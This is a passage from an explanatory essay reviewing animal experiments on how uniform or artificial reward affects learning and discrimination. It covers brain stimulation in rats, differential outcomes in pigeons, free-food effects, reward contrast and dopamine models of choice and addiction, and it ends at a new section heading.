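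Rats can also use the pulses as information. For *On the Similarity Between the Reinforcing and the Discriminative Properties* (2022), researchers at the National Autonomous University of Mexico first measured how hard 14 rats would work for stimulation. To earn each burst, a rat had to hold down a lever for one, two or four seconds, and the researchers lowered the current in steps of about a fifth. The rats weighed the reward against the effort. They spent less time working as the current fell, and it took a stronger current to keep them working when they had to hold the lever for four seconds.

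The researchers then used bursts of current as signals. A strong burst meant that one lever would give the reward, and a burst a quarter as strong meant the other would. The reward for a correct choice was the same in both cases, so a rat had to use the signal to know which lever to hold. Five rats learned this and chose correctly 90–98% of the time.

The researchers also tested signals of intermediate strength to find the point at which the rats switched levers. This point hardly moved when the rats had to hold the lever for longer. Effort therefore affected how much the rats would do for stimulation, but had little effect on how they interpreted it. However, the researchers had not measured the weakest current each rat could detect, so the rats may have been telling a strong burst from a barely noticeable one.

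Four rats lost their electrodes before they finished. Of the ten that kept them, five so strongly preferred the lever that had rewarded them in the effort test that the researchers couldn't measure their discrimination reliably. This preference is a sign of inflexibility, but those five had spent about 80 sessions working at that lever. The study had no comparison group that had worked for food for as long, and such rats might have formed an equally strong habit.

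In *Optoception*, several groups of mice learned to use optogenetic stimulation as a cue. Two groups also found it rewarding, since they readily pressed a lever to receive it, but other groups did not. All of them used the cue equally well, so stimulation could guide a choice without being rewarding, and being rewarding didn't make it less useful.

The evidence that stimulation narrows what animals choose to do is stronger than the evidence that it weakens their discrimination. A rat may neglect food to press for pulses, but it will still learn to tell bright from dim if the pulses depend on it. The five rats that stayed with their old lever had trouble switching, which is different from being unable to tell two signals apart.

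### What happens to learning after stimulation?

In another kind of experiment, stimulation comes after a task and isn't the reward for doing it. A rat might learn to escape from a pool and then go to a separate box to stimulate its brain. The stimulation follows the whole training session, including the rat's mistakes, so it doesn't mark any one choice as correct. If it affects later performance, it may do so by changing how the rat stores what it has learned.

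In *Intracranial self-stimulation also facilitates learning in a visual discrimination task*, García-Brito, Morgado-Bernal and colleagues (2016) used this design to test both discrimination and reversal. They implanted electrodes in 42 male rats. Two lost their electrodes and three stopped responding to stimulation, which left 18 in the stimulation group and 19 that received no current.

The rats swam in a pool two metres wide with two squares hanging above it, one with vertical stripes and the other with horizontal stripes. They could escape onto a clear platform just under the water near only one of the squares. García-Brito and colleagues kept changing the positions of the squares, so the rats had to learn which pattern to follow rather than remember a place. The rats had six trials a day for five days, with up to 90 seconds to find the platform each time.

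Immediately after each day's training, the rats in the stimulation group went to a box with a lever and gave themselves 2,500 bursts of current to the medial forebrain bundle. Each burst lasted 0.3 seconds. The other rats spent 45 minutes in the box without stimulation.

On the first day, before treatment, the two groups made similar numbers of errors. By the third day the stimulated rats were making fewer, and the difference was largest on the fifth day. Most of the stimulated rats swam directly towards the correct square, while the unstimulated rats more often visited the wrong one first.

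However, the stimulated rats did not escape any faster. García-Brito and colleagues noticed that some rats went to the correct square but missed the platform by a few millimetres, which delayed their escape. In a further experiment with the squares closer to the edge of the pool, stimulated rats did escape faster by the last session.

Three days after training ended, García-Brito and colleagues removed the platform and let each rat swim for a minute. The stimulated rats crossed the platform's former position more often than the other group and made fewer errors in the first 30 seconds. But neither group spent more time than chance in the correct part of the pool, so the evidence for a lasting memory was stronger on some measures than on others.

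The experimenters then reversed the task by putting the platform near the square that had been wrong. They guided each rat to it and let the rat stay there for 15 seconds. After a two-minute wait, each rat had three trials to find the platform on its own. This time the stimulated rats took longer and made more errors. García-Brito and colleagues concluded that the treatment had impaired cognitive flexibility by strengthening the original memory.

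The statistical evidence for this is modest. If stimulation made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 4% of the time for escape times and 3% of the time for errors. The paper also labels the test statistic for escape times as a t value, but the number matches the reported probability only if it is an F value, a related statistic. This may be just a labelling error, but it is another reason to repeat the experiment.

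Three trials are also too few to show whether the stimulated rats, which were slower to start reversing, would have caught up with more practice.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory seems to show the opposite effect. Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres describe how Soriano-Mas and colleagues (2005) trained rats to alternate between the arms of a T-shaped maze. On each trial, a rat made a sample run and then, after a delay of 10 seconds (later 30), a second run in which it had to choose an arm. In the final phase, the experimenters sometimes started the second run from the opposite side of the maze, and only rats that had stimulated their brains after the daily sessions could then choose correctly.

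A rat that starts from the opposite side has to turn a different way to reach the same place. It will make mistakes if it has learned only a series of turns, but it can still find the correct arm if it knows the layout of the room. The stimulated rats seemed to have learned something they could use from a new position.

The two experiments therefore test different kinds of flexibility. In the maze, the rule stayed the same and the rats had to apply it from somewhere new, so a stronger memory would help. In the pool, the rule changed and the old memory pointed to the wrong square. Stimulation could therefore strengthen memory in both experiments, yet improve performance in the maze and worsen it in the pool.

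### Why did stimulation make reversal harder?

García-Brito and colleagues attribute the reversal problem to stronger consolidation, the process that makes a recent memory more lasting. A small calculation shows how this could slow reversal even if the rats learned new things as quickly as before.

Suppose a rat assigns each square a value between 0 and 1 and swims to the square with the higher value. Suppose also that it learns about both squares on each trial after the swap, so the old square's value falls by 20% and the new square's value rises by 20% of its distance from 1. The new square starts at 0, and the old square starts at 0.9 for a rat with a strong memory and 0.5 for a rat with a weaker one.

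| Completed reversal trials | Strong memory: old square / new square | Weaker memory: old square / new square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.49 |

Both rats learn at the same rate, but the one with the weaker memory prefers the new square after two trials and gets the third right, while the one with the strong memory gets all three wrong. In a test of only three trials, better learning of the first rule could therefore look like a loss of flexibility.

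If stimulation strengthens whatever an animal has just learned, it should also help the animal learn that a rule no longer applies. Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres describe preliminary work from 2017 that tested a similar idea. Rats learned to avoid a shock that followed a warning signal, then had two daily sessions in which the signal came without the shock. This procedure is called extinction because the learned response gradually weakens.

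Rats that stimulated their brains after the extinction sessions showed more extinction on the second day than unstimulated rats, but four weeks later the old response had returned to a similar degree in both groups.

Timing may explain why stimulation doesn't always have this effect. In work published by the same laboratory in 2020, ten daily sessions of stimulation helped rats keep an older avoidance memory and made it harder to extinguish. Stimulation may help an animal adapt when it comes soon after the animal learns that a danger has passed, but may make adapting harder when it preserves the earlier memory.

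Other experiments suggest that stimulation affects how memories are stored. In one, rats learned to avoid a shock and took a memory test the next day. Stimulation immediately after training improved their performance, but stimulation immediately before the test did not. If stimulation had helped mainly by making the rats more alert or eager during the test, giving it just before the test should have helped too.

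In another experiment, a three-second tone reminded rats of their training before they received stimulation. A day later, these rats remembered more than rats that had received only the reminder or only the stimulation. The reminder may have made the old memory easier to strengthen. Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres also report that rats given stimulation after learning a pool task had more branching in some cells of the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. This branching might explain how stimulation improves memory, but the finding doesn't prove that it does.

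Stronger storage after training can't be the whole explanation, because stimulation also improved avoidance learning when rats received it immediately before each training session. Repeated stimulation can even help with later learning when it isn't linked to any particular training.

General arousal could explain some of these wider effects. The medial forebrain bundle connects many parts of the brain, and stimulating it makes an animal more alert. This might help the animal learn more from a training session that follows and store the memory of one it has just finished.

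Another possibility is that the reward itself improves learning. According to a theory from the 1970s, an action leaves a short-lived memory trace, and a reward that arrives soon afterwards helps to make the trace permanent. But an experiment from 1978 found that stimulation could improve conditioning even when it was too weak to be rewarding. This suggests that reward isn't essential to the improvement, though it may still add to it.

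Pressing the lever doesn't seem to be essential either. In *Protocol to assess rewarding brain stimulation*, Vila-Solés, García-Brito and colleagues (2022) compared six rats that pressed a lever for stimulation, six that received the same amount from an experimenter and five that received none. All the rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool using objects around the room, such as a beach ball and a teddy bear.

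After treatment began, both stimulated groups found the platform faster than the unstimulated rats. The two forms of stimulation worked about equally well, so neither the exercise of pressing nor control over the current can explain the whole benefit. However, the groups were small, so a moderate difference between the two forms could have gone undetected.

Vila-Solés and colleagues also gave the rats a memory test three days after the last training session, then looked for signs of recent nerve-cell activity. In a brain region involved in arousal, rats that had pressed the lever showed more activity than rats stimulated by the experimenter, but the lever-pressing rats had not learned the task any better. This is only weak evidence against arousal as an explanation, because the measurement came three days after treatment.

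The rats that didn't press are a partial example of uniform reward, since the pulses came whatever they did in the box. They still learned well in the pool, where the reward of finding the platform depended on what they did. So constant reward in one setting doesn't necessarily stop an animal from learning in another where different actions have different results. Vila-Solés and colleagues didn't test reversal learning, so their experiment can't show whether these rats would have found it harder to adapt when the rewarded choice changed.

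Researchers could distinguish a stronger memory from a loss of flexibility by giving unstimulated rats extra training until they chose as accurately as stimulated rats, then reversing the task for both groups. If the groups had equal difficulty, stronger memory would probably explain the original result. If the stimulated rats still did worse, it would be more likely that the treatment had also made them less flexible.

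Researchers could also give some rats stimulation after each reversal session. If the stimulation strengthened the new rule, those rats should learn the reversal faster than unstimulated rats. If they still learned more slowly, an explanation based on consolidation would look much weaker.

### Would the effects be the same if stimulation never stopped?

Brief sessions of stimulation can greatly improve learning. Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres report that rats tested a day after training and stimulation remembered as well as untreated rats tested after seven days. The benefits were often greatest in animals that would otherwise have learned poorly. In one experiment, damage to the lateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats, stopped rats from learning to avoid a shock. Rats with this damage that received stimulation after training did better than undamaged rats that received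 no stimulation.

However, much of this research comes from a small group. Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres wrote in 2022 that only two laboratories in the world were intensively studying how ICSS affects memory, the one they lead in Spain and another in India. Their work includes the pool reversal, the T-maze experiment and the comparison of self-given and experimenter-given stimulation. Other researchers found memory benefits in the 1970s and 1980s, so the general effect has wider support than the reversal result.

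The laboratory in India has found that repeated stimulation can reduce learning problems in rats with a drug-induced condition that resembles depression. This is encouraging for treatment, but it doesn't show how stimulation would affect a healthy animal's ability to abandon an old rule.

These experiments also used limited amounts of stimulation. In the visual discrimination study, 2,500 daily bursts of 0.3 seconds add up to 12.5 minutes of current, or just over an hour across the five days. The rats then had three days without stimulation before the reversal test. Any difficulty with reversal was therefore an after-effect of brief treatment, and the experiment doesn't show how flexible the rats would have been with the current switched on.

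A burst of stimulation after a training session could help an animal remember what has just happened. But continuous stimulation would accompany correct choices, mistakes and irrelevant events alike, so it might not favour one memory over another. A rat could still learn from other rewards, such as escape from water, unless the stimulation mattered so much to it that those rewards no longer affected its behaviour.

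## What do animals learn when the same reward follows everything?

Food allows a more direct test of uniform reward than brain stimulation does, because an experimenter can easily control when an animal gets it and for what. One method is to give the same food for every correct choice and nothing for a mistake. The animal still has a reason to choose correctly, but the reward no longer helps it tell one correct choice from another. Another method is to deliver food whatever the animal does, which makes the reward strictly uniform for the length of the session.

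### Do different rewards make a discrimination easier?

In 1970, Milton Trapold trained rats to make one response after one signal and a different response after another. Some rats earned sugar water for one correct response and food pellets for the other, while the rest earned the same reward for both. *Enhancement of pigeons' conditional discrimination performance by expectancies of reinforcement and nonreinforcement* (Peterson, Wheeler and Trapold, 1980) reports that the rats with two different rewards learned faster. *The Differential Outcomes Procedure Enhances Adherence to Treatment* reports that they also reached a higher final accuracy. Psychologists call this the differential outcomes effect.

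Other researchers found the effect in rats when the rewards differed only in size or in how soon they arrived, and in dogs avoiding shocks to different parts of the body.

Trapold's explanation was that each signal makes the animal expect a particular outcome, and that this expectation acts as an extra cue. A rat that gets sugar after one signal and pellets after the other can use both the signal and the expected reward to choose its response. A rat that always gets pellets expects them after both signals, so it can use only the signals. To test this, Trapold taught some rats in advance which reward would follow each signal and taught others the wrong pairing. The rats taught the correct pairing learned the task faster.

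Peterson and colleagues took the idea further by making one of the two outcomes no food. They trained 12 pigeons to peck a key that lit up red or green, then choose between a key with vertical lines and a key with horizontal lines. Vertical was correct after green, and horizontal after red. Every correct choice earned three seconds of access to grain. After 45 sessions, the pigeons were right on 85–90% of trials.

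Four of the pigeons then continued to get grain for every correct choice. Another four got grain for only one kind of correct choice, such as vertical after green, and heard a short tone after the other kind. The last four got grain for an unpredictable half of their correct choices of both kinds. After a mistake, a pigeon had to repeat the trial, so choosing correctly brought the next chance of food closer even when it earned no grain.

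Peterson and colleagues then added a half-second gap between the colour and the lines. The pigeons with two different outcomes stayed at 95% correct. Those that always got grain fell to 78%, and those with unpredictable grain fell to 69%. With more practice, the pigeons that always got grain caught up, but they dropped behind again when the gap reached two seconds. The pigeons with different outcomes were still right about 90% of the time with a five-second gap, although they got only half as much grain for their correct choices.

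A delay makes the difference larger, perhaps because an expectation lasts longer than the memory of a colour. Suppose that after five seconds a pigeon remembers the colour on 20% of trials and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 20% + 40% = 60% of trials. Now suppose it can also get the answer from an expectation on three quarters of the trials where it has forgotten the colour. It will then guess on only 20% of trials, and be right on 20% + 60% + 10% = 90%.

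The groups were small, and some pigeons in the two less accurate groups had been pecking the side keys during the gap, which could have made their choices random. In another experiment, Peterson and colleagues cancelled any trial in which a pigeon did this and showed every colour for exactly four seconds. The pigeons with different outcomes still did better.

The experimenters then began giving these pigeons grain for every correct choice. Their accuracy fell from about 95% to 70%, and it rose above 90% again when the different outcomes returned. Trapold's theory explains the fall, because red and green now led the pigeons to expect the same outcome. If reward only strengthened whatever an animal had just done, the extra grain should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged.

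Other evidence suggests that an expected reward can guide a choice. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes experiments in which a picture of a pear told people to press right to earn an apple, while a picture of an apple told them to press left to earn a pear. People learned this more slowly than when each picture matched its reward. When they saw the pear, the thought of the apple they were about to earn seems to have prompted them to press left. *The Differential Outcomes Effect in Pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that researchers still have questions about what kind of expectation the different outcomes produce.

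### Do things with the same outcome come to seem alike?

Sharing an outcome can also affect what an animal does later, in a new task. *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood* defines acquired equivalence as a form of learning in which animals or people generalise more between two things that look different but have led to similar outcomes. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes a test with pigeons:

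1. A pigeon learns to choose a circle after it sees either a red light or a vertical line. It also learns to choose a dot after either a green light or a horizontal line.
2. The pigeon then learns to choose a blue light after the red light. It doesn't see the vertical line during this stage.
3. The experimenters show the vertical line and see whether the pigeon chooses blue.

Pigeons tended to choose blue, although they had never seen the vertical line and the blue light together. They seemed to have grouped the red light with the vertical line because both had meant "choose the circle".

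In experiments like this, the same food normally rewards every correct choice. The pigeons still sorted the four signals into two groups, according to which choice was correct after each signal. If a shared reward were enough to make things seem alike, they should have treated all four signals as one group. So animals can distinguish between things that lead to the same reward, provided those things differ in some other way.

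Rats can learn even when every signal has the same average reward. *Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants* describes an experiment by Honey and Ward-Robinson that used two sounds and four boxes. In two of the boxes, food followed a tone but not a clicking sound. In the other two, food followed the clicking sound but not the tone. Each sound and each box was therefore paired with food half the time. The rats still learned to go to the feeder only when the combination of sound and box meant food.

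Animals can also link two things through something other than reward. *Mediated configural learning in rats* describes a 1991 experiment in which Honey and Hall gave rats two mixed drinks that had one flavour in common. They then gave the rats one of the other two flavours with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Afterwards the rats also rejected the remaining flavour, which had never been paired with illness. It may have reminded them of the shared flavour, which they now associated with being ill, or they may have stored all three flavours as a single memory.

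Grouping things in this way is often useful. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* gives the example of a child who has met only friendly dogs. If an adult says that some dogs bite, the child can apply this to real dogs because the child groups the word "dog" with the animal. But grouping can cause mistakes when two things that used to have the same outcome begin to have different ones.

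Acquired equivalence can be weak. *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* reports an experiment in which people saw related items that had been blended so that some pairs looked more alike than others. They showed acquired equivalence more often than chance when the blend was 50% or 75%, but not when it was 1% or 25%. A shared association apparently produced the effect only when the items also looked alike.

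Learning to tell things apart and learning to group them also seem to be partly separate abilities. Myers and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's disease had trouble learning the original pairs, while people with shrinkage of the hippocampus had trouble extending what they had learned to new pairs. According to the title of the paper on the four-box experiment, older people can discriminate well and still show less acquired equivalence. If uniform reward made people group too many things together, they might still be able to tell those things apart when they had a reason to.

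### Does free food make animals lazy?

In 1972, Engberg and colleagues reported that pigeons were slower to learn to peck a lit key if they had previously received free food. They suggested that the pigeons had "learned laziness". The idea resembles learned helplessness, a theory of why animals that have had shocks they couldn't escape are often slow to learn to escape later ones. According to the theory, these animals have learned that what they do makes no difference.

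Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz questioned the idea of learned laziness in *Pitfalls Of Organismic Concepts* (1973). Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck tested another explanation in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking* (1974), that habits from the earlier training get in the way of pecking. They trained some pigeons to hop on a treadle for food and gave others free food. Neither experience had much effect on how fast the pigeons learned to peck a key, but both could affect how much they pecked later.

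Pigeons that had learned to hop on the treadle pecked less when it was still in the box than when it had been removed. This suggests that hopping competed with pecking, because if the training had made the pigeons generally hard-working, the treadle's presence shouldn't have mattered. The pigeons that had been given free food also pecked less, perhaps because they had picked up habits such as waiting by the feeder.

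Welker (1976), in *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons*, found that pigeons were slower to learn to press a treadle for grain after a long period of free grain. The slowing was greater when the connection between pressing and grain was more complicated. This suggests that free food may impair learning most when it is hard to work out which actions produce it.

Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test*, looked for the same effect in a discrimination task. He divided 40 rats into four groups. One group earned food pellets by pressing a bar. Each rat in a second group got a pellet whenever its partner in the first group earned one, regardless of what it was doing. A third group found all of a session's pellets already in the food cup, and a fourth stayed in their home cages and got extra food.

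All the rats then had to learn to alternate left and right turns in a T-shaped maze. Another experimenter had changed the marks on the rats, so Job didn't know which group each one came from during testing. He counted the trials each rat needed to make five correct choices in a row.

| How the rats had received their food | Average trials needed |
|---|---|
| Earned by pressing a bar | 41.2 |
| In the home cage | 52.9 |
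| All at once, at the start of each session | 58.6 |
| At times set by another rat's presses | 65.2 |

The rats that got pellets regardless of what they did needed about 12 more trials than the rats that had stayed at home, an increase of 23%. They ran through the maze just as fast, so they weren't simply less active or less eager for food. Their speed also makes some competing habits unlikely, but not all. A habit of always turning the same way, for instance, would cause errors without slowing a rat down.

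The group that got its pellets all at once makes the result less certain. These rats had also been fed in the box without working for the food, and the difference between them and the slowest group was small enough to be due to chance. Job suggests that they too had learned something about lack of control, since nothing they did affected when the food arrived. That could be right, but control over the food may matter less than the comparison with the home-cage rats suggests.

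Other experiments have had mixed results. Job lists some in which free food slowed rats' later learning, one in which it had no effect and others in which it helped. In a 1984 study, rats previously given free food ran down a straight alley faster than other rats in one of four stages of testing, and about as fast in the other three. Job thinks the type of test may explain some of the disagreement. A rat in a straight alley only has to run to the end, so it can do well even if it is bad at working out which choices lead to reward. He also notes that the effect Welker found in pigeons lasted only a few trials.

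Free food doesn't always stop animals from working for food. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain while identical grain was freely available, and that rats pressed a lever for pellets with free pellets beside them. But Welker and Weidenman (1978), in *Do rats and pigeons readily acquire instrumental responses for food*, point out that continuing to work when free food is available is different from learning to work in the first place. An animal might keep up a habit that it would never have started if food had always been free.

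Animals often stop responding when their actions no longer affect the reward. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* describes several experiments in which pigeons first pecked a key for food and then got food at similar intervals whether they pecked or not. In many of these, pecking became much less frequent, often falling almost to zero. A pigeon that stops pecking saves effort, and it must be sensitive in some way to the fact that pecking no longer affects when food comes.

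The old behaviour can also come back quickly. In *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement* (Epstein and Skinner, 1980), hungry pigeons pecked rapidly at a moving dot that appeared before food. When the food kept coming but was no longer linked to the dot, the pigeons almost stopped pecking. When the food stopped altogether, every pigeon began pecking again, at nearly 200 pecks a minute. The pigeons had not forgotten the behaviour while food was arriving regardless of the dot.

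### What happens when a steady reward gets worse?

Animals that have had the same good reward for days can react strongly when it gets worse. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* traces this research to a 1928 experiment by Elliott, who trained rats to run through a maze for bran mash and then replaced the mash with sunflower seeds, which they liked less. The rats ran more slowly and went into more blind alleys. They even ran more slowly than rats given seeds from the start. In 1942, Crespi found a similar drop in running speed when he reduced the amount of food instead of changing the type.

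*Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* describes the standard modern test for this effect. Experimenters give rats a 32% sugar solution for five minutes a day for ten days, then a 4% solution for five days. A comparison group gets the 4% solution throughout. There is a contrast effect if, after the switch, the rats that had the stronger solution drink less than the comparison group.

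Ordinary learning from prediction errors can't easily explain why they drink less. Suppose a rat values the solution according to its strength, and each day moves its estimate halfway towards what it gets. After the change, its estimate will fall from 32 to 18, then to 11, then to 7.5. It will approach 4, the estimate of a rat that has only had the weak solution, but never go below it. Many researchers therefore think that an unexpectedly poor reward also causes an unpleasant emotional state, such as frustration, though others disagree.

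The reaction to a weaker reward is often brief. *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats* describes an experiment in which rats drank the same strong solution in 16 sessions. When the solution became weaker, they drank less than the comparison rats for two sessions, but not clearly less in the third. How long the reaction lasts can also depend on how the animal has been handled. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, experimenters picked up some mice by the tail and others in a tunnel. Both groups reacted when their sugar solution became weaker, but only the mice picked up by the tail were still reacting in the second test period.

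These rats and mice had to drink to get the sugar, so their reward was steady over time but still depended on what they did. Even after 16 sessions of it, the rats noticed a change. Elliott's rats did make more mistakes in the maze, but only after the reward got worse.

Contrast between rewards is a problem for David Pearce's idea of graded bliss, in which smaller amounts of pleasure replace pain. Rats that have never had anything stronger readily drink a 4% sugar solution, but rats used to 32% behave as though disappointed by it. If that behaviour reflects how they feel, a life in which every experience was good by today's standards might still include frustration whenever things became less good than expected. That frustration might be a useful signal, but it would also be unpleasant.

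### How much discrimination do animals lose?

Varying the reward also helps people learn, and the benefit is large enough to matter in practice. *The use of the differential outcomes procedure* cites studies in which children, young adults and older adults learned faster and remembered more when each correct answer had its own reward. It also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by McCormack and colleagues, which found medium to medium-large improvements.

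The largest loss came in the last experiment by Peterson and colleagues, which used 12 new pigeons. The four that got grain for every correct choice learned to match the lines to the colours more slowly than the others. When the gap between the colour and the lines reached ten seconds, their accuracy fell to chance and stayed there for ten sessions. The experimenters then stopped giving them grain for one kind of correct choice. The pigeons began to improve at once, and eventually chose correctly about 90% of the time with a gap of 15 seconds.

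For those ten sessions, the pigeons showed no sign of discrimination. They had been able to do the same task without a gap, so they could tell red from green and knew which lines went with each. But they couldn't remember the information for ten seconds without different expectations to help them. They later recovered, so they had not lost the ability permanently.

Even these pigeons got nothing for a mistake, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if every choice had earned the same reward. Job's second group of rats came closer to that condition, since nothing they did affected when their pellets arrived. All of them later learned the maze, but they had spent only seven sessions in the box over eight days and were hungry for most of the time outside it.

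## What happens to judgement when dopamine or mood is raised?

Free food changes what an animal can learn from its rewards, but its brain still responds to them normally. Drugs, genetic changes and electrodes can change the response itself, often by acting on dopamine. Their effects depend partly on timing, because brief bursts of dopamine seem to drive learning, while the background level between bursts seems to affect how closely an animal acts on what it has learned. A person could have more dopamine without feeling happier, so mood is a separate matter.

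### What do brief bursts of dopamine do?

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from the midbrains of macaques. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, less when an expected reward didn't come, and no differently when a reward came as expected, which matches the pattern of prediction errors. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, each burst of firing lasts only one or two tenths of a second.

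This match doesn't prove that the bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used an effect called blocking to test whether they do. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone means sugar, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same sugar. The rat will learn little about the light because the tone already predicts the sugar, so the prediction error is zero.

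Steinberg and colleagues used a laser to make dopamine neurons fire as rats collected sugar they already expected. When a cue added during this training later appeared on its own, these rats responded to it more than rats that had not received the extra bursts. The bursts apparently had the same effect as sugar that was better than expected.

The same technique made rats slower to adjust when plain water replaced the sugar water or nothing came at all. Rats that received a burst at that moment kept looking for the sugar water longer. Losing the sugar might produce a prediction error of −1 and the burst might add 1, so the two would cancel and the rat would not learn from the loss. A reward system that fired after every outcome could therefore make an animal less adaptable even if its senses and memory worked normally.

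Researchers disagree about what animals learn from the dopamine bursts. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw one picture before juice and another before juice plus stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the picture paired with stimulation, as if it had become more valuable.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to learn which events followed a cue, whether or not those events were rewarding, but didn't make the cue itself valuable to them. If that is right, dopamine bursts could help an animal learn how its surroundings work, as well as which actions bring reward.

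### Could a drug's value keep rising?

Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine chemically, even when the user fully expects their effects. The neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), built a model of addiction on this fact. He assumed that a drug adds an amount D to the prediction error and that learning can never bring the error below D:

prediction error = the larger of D and (reward + γ × next value − expected value + D)

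In one of his simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and D was 0.025. Suppose nothing of value follows the drug. When the agent expects 1, the ordinary part of the error is 1 − 1 = 0, but the drug still adds 0.025, so the estimate rises. When the agent expects 1.5, the sum in brackets is 1 − 1.5 + 0.025 = −0.475. This would normally lower the estimate, but the model uses 0.025 instead, so the estimate keeps rising.

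The estimate rises slowly. If the agent adds a tenth of each error to its estimate, each dose adds 0.0025, so going from 1 to 2 would take 400 more doses. A person offered a choice between the drug and something worth 1.8 would therefore choose correctly at first, but would wrongly choose the drug once its estimated value passed 1.8.

This result depends on the rule that the error can't fall below D. Without that rule, the estimate would settle at 1.025, where the error is zero (1 − 1.025 + 0.025 = 0), and the drug would seem only slightly better than it is.

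In the simulations, the agents still responded to alternatives and costs, but less than they should have. A larger competing reward made them choose the drug less often, though this effect weakened with experience. When Redish raised the cost of each option, drug choices fell about half as steeply as choices of natural rewards. He thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value really grows without limit, since the brain probably compensates. In another version of the model, where each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, the agents behaved similarly but all the values stayed finite.

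Like the rats that gave up food for stimulation, such an agent can still compare its options but has the wrong value for one of them. However, Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that if the brain keeps its values within a fixed range, the drug's growing value would push all the others towards zero. Suppose food is worth 2, company 1 and the drug 10. If the drug's value rises to 100 and the brain divides every value by ten to stay within its range, food and company shrink to 0.2 and 0.1. The difference between them might then be too small to notice, so one inflated reward could make a person less able to tell other rewards apart.

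Under the model, a drug always produces a positive error, so a rat should learn about a second cue for the drug even when the first cue already predicts it. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007. The first cue blocked learning about the second, as it does with ordinary rewards, so learning had apparently cancelled the error.

In another test, in 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, however small, but the results didn't fit this prediction either.

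The model may still describe some animals. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, tested rats with both food and nicotine. All the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. The exceptions, rats that responded especially strongly to nicotine, learned about the second cue as Redish had predicted. Since most people and animals that take drugs don't become addicted, a model that fits only a minority could still be useful. But researchers proposed this explanation after the first tests had failed, so it needs more testing.

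*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) offers another way to keep part of the idea. In its model, long-term drug use raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal. The model allows for blocking with cocaine. It also predicts that heavy users will become more impulsive about ordinary rewards, so their judgement would suffer even when no drug was on offer.

### Does a higher background level make choices worse?

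Raising the background level of dopamine might make animals' choices depend more closely on past rewards. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* describes how Beeler and colleagues tested this in mice with a genetic change that slows the removal of dopamine from the space between brain cells. Each mouse had to earn all its food by pressing two levers in its cage. One lever gave a pellet for 20 presses. The other required 40 presses at first, rising to 200 or more over the experiment. The levers swapped requirements every 20 to 40 minutes.

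Ordinary mice came to favour whichever lever took less work. The mice with raised dopamine noticed just as quickly when the levers swapped, but then pressed both about equally. They worked harder for their food and ate more of it for their size without gaining extra weight. When the easier lever stayed in the same place, they chose about as well as ordinary mice, so they could tell the difference in effort and cared about it.

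To find out what had changed, the experimenters fitted a learning model to the choices of ten mice of each type. The model estimates the value of each lever from recent rewards and then converts the difference into a probability:

chance of choosing the better lever = 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

The number β sets how strongly value guides choice. When it is zero, the mouse chooses at random. Ordinary mice and mice with raised dopamine learned at almost the same rate, 0.042 and 0.044, but β was about 40 in the ordinary mice and 26 in the others. If we ignore the model's allowance for habits such as returning to the last lever, a difference in value of 0.05 would lead an ordinary mouse to choose the better lever 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a mouse with raised dopamine.

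So the mice had learned what the levers were worth but made less use of that knowledge; they hadn't become greedier. This could be an advantage when what the options are worth changes without warning, because an animal that keeps trying the worse option will notice sooner when it improves. In this experiment, though, it mostly made the mice do extra work.

Other experiments make a simple rule about background dopamine unlikely. Khamassi and colleagues describe a theory that predicts the opposite, that more dopamine makes animals stick more closely to the best option. Consistent with this, *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats* reports that rats chose more randomly when a drug blocked their dopamine receptors. Choice may be most precise at some middle level of dopamine, or the two results may differ because the mice had extra dopamine all their lives, whereas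 the rats received a drug that also weakened their brief dopamine bursts.

Raised dopamine doesn't always make animals less flexible. In *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning*, Rossi and Yin (2015) studied mice that completely lacked the protein that clears dopamine. When licking a spout stopped producing a reward, these mice varied their licking within ten licks and gave up sooner than ordinary mice, whose licking changed gradually.

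### Does dopamine medication hide bad outcomes?

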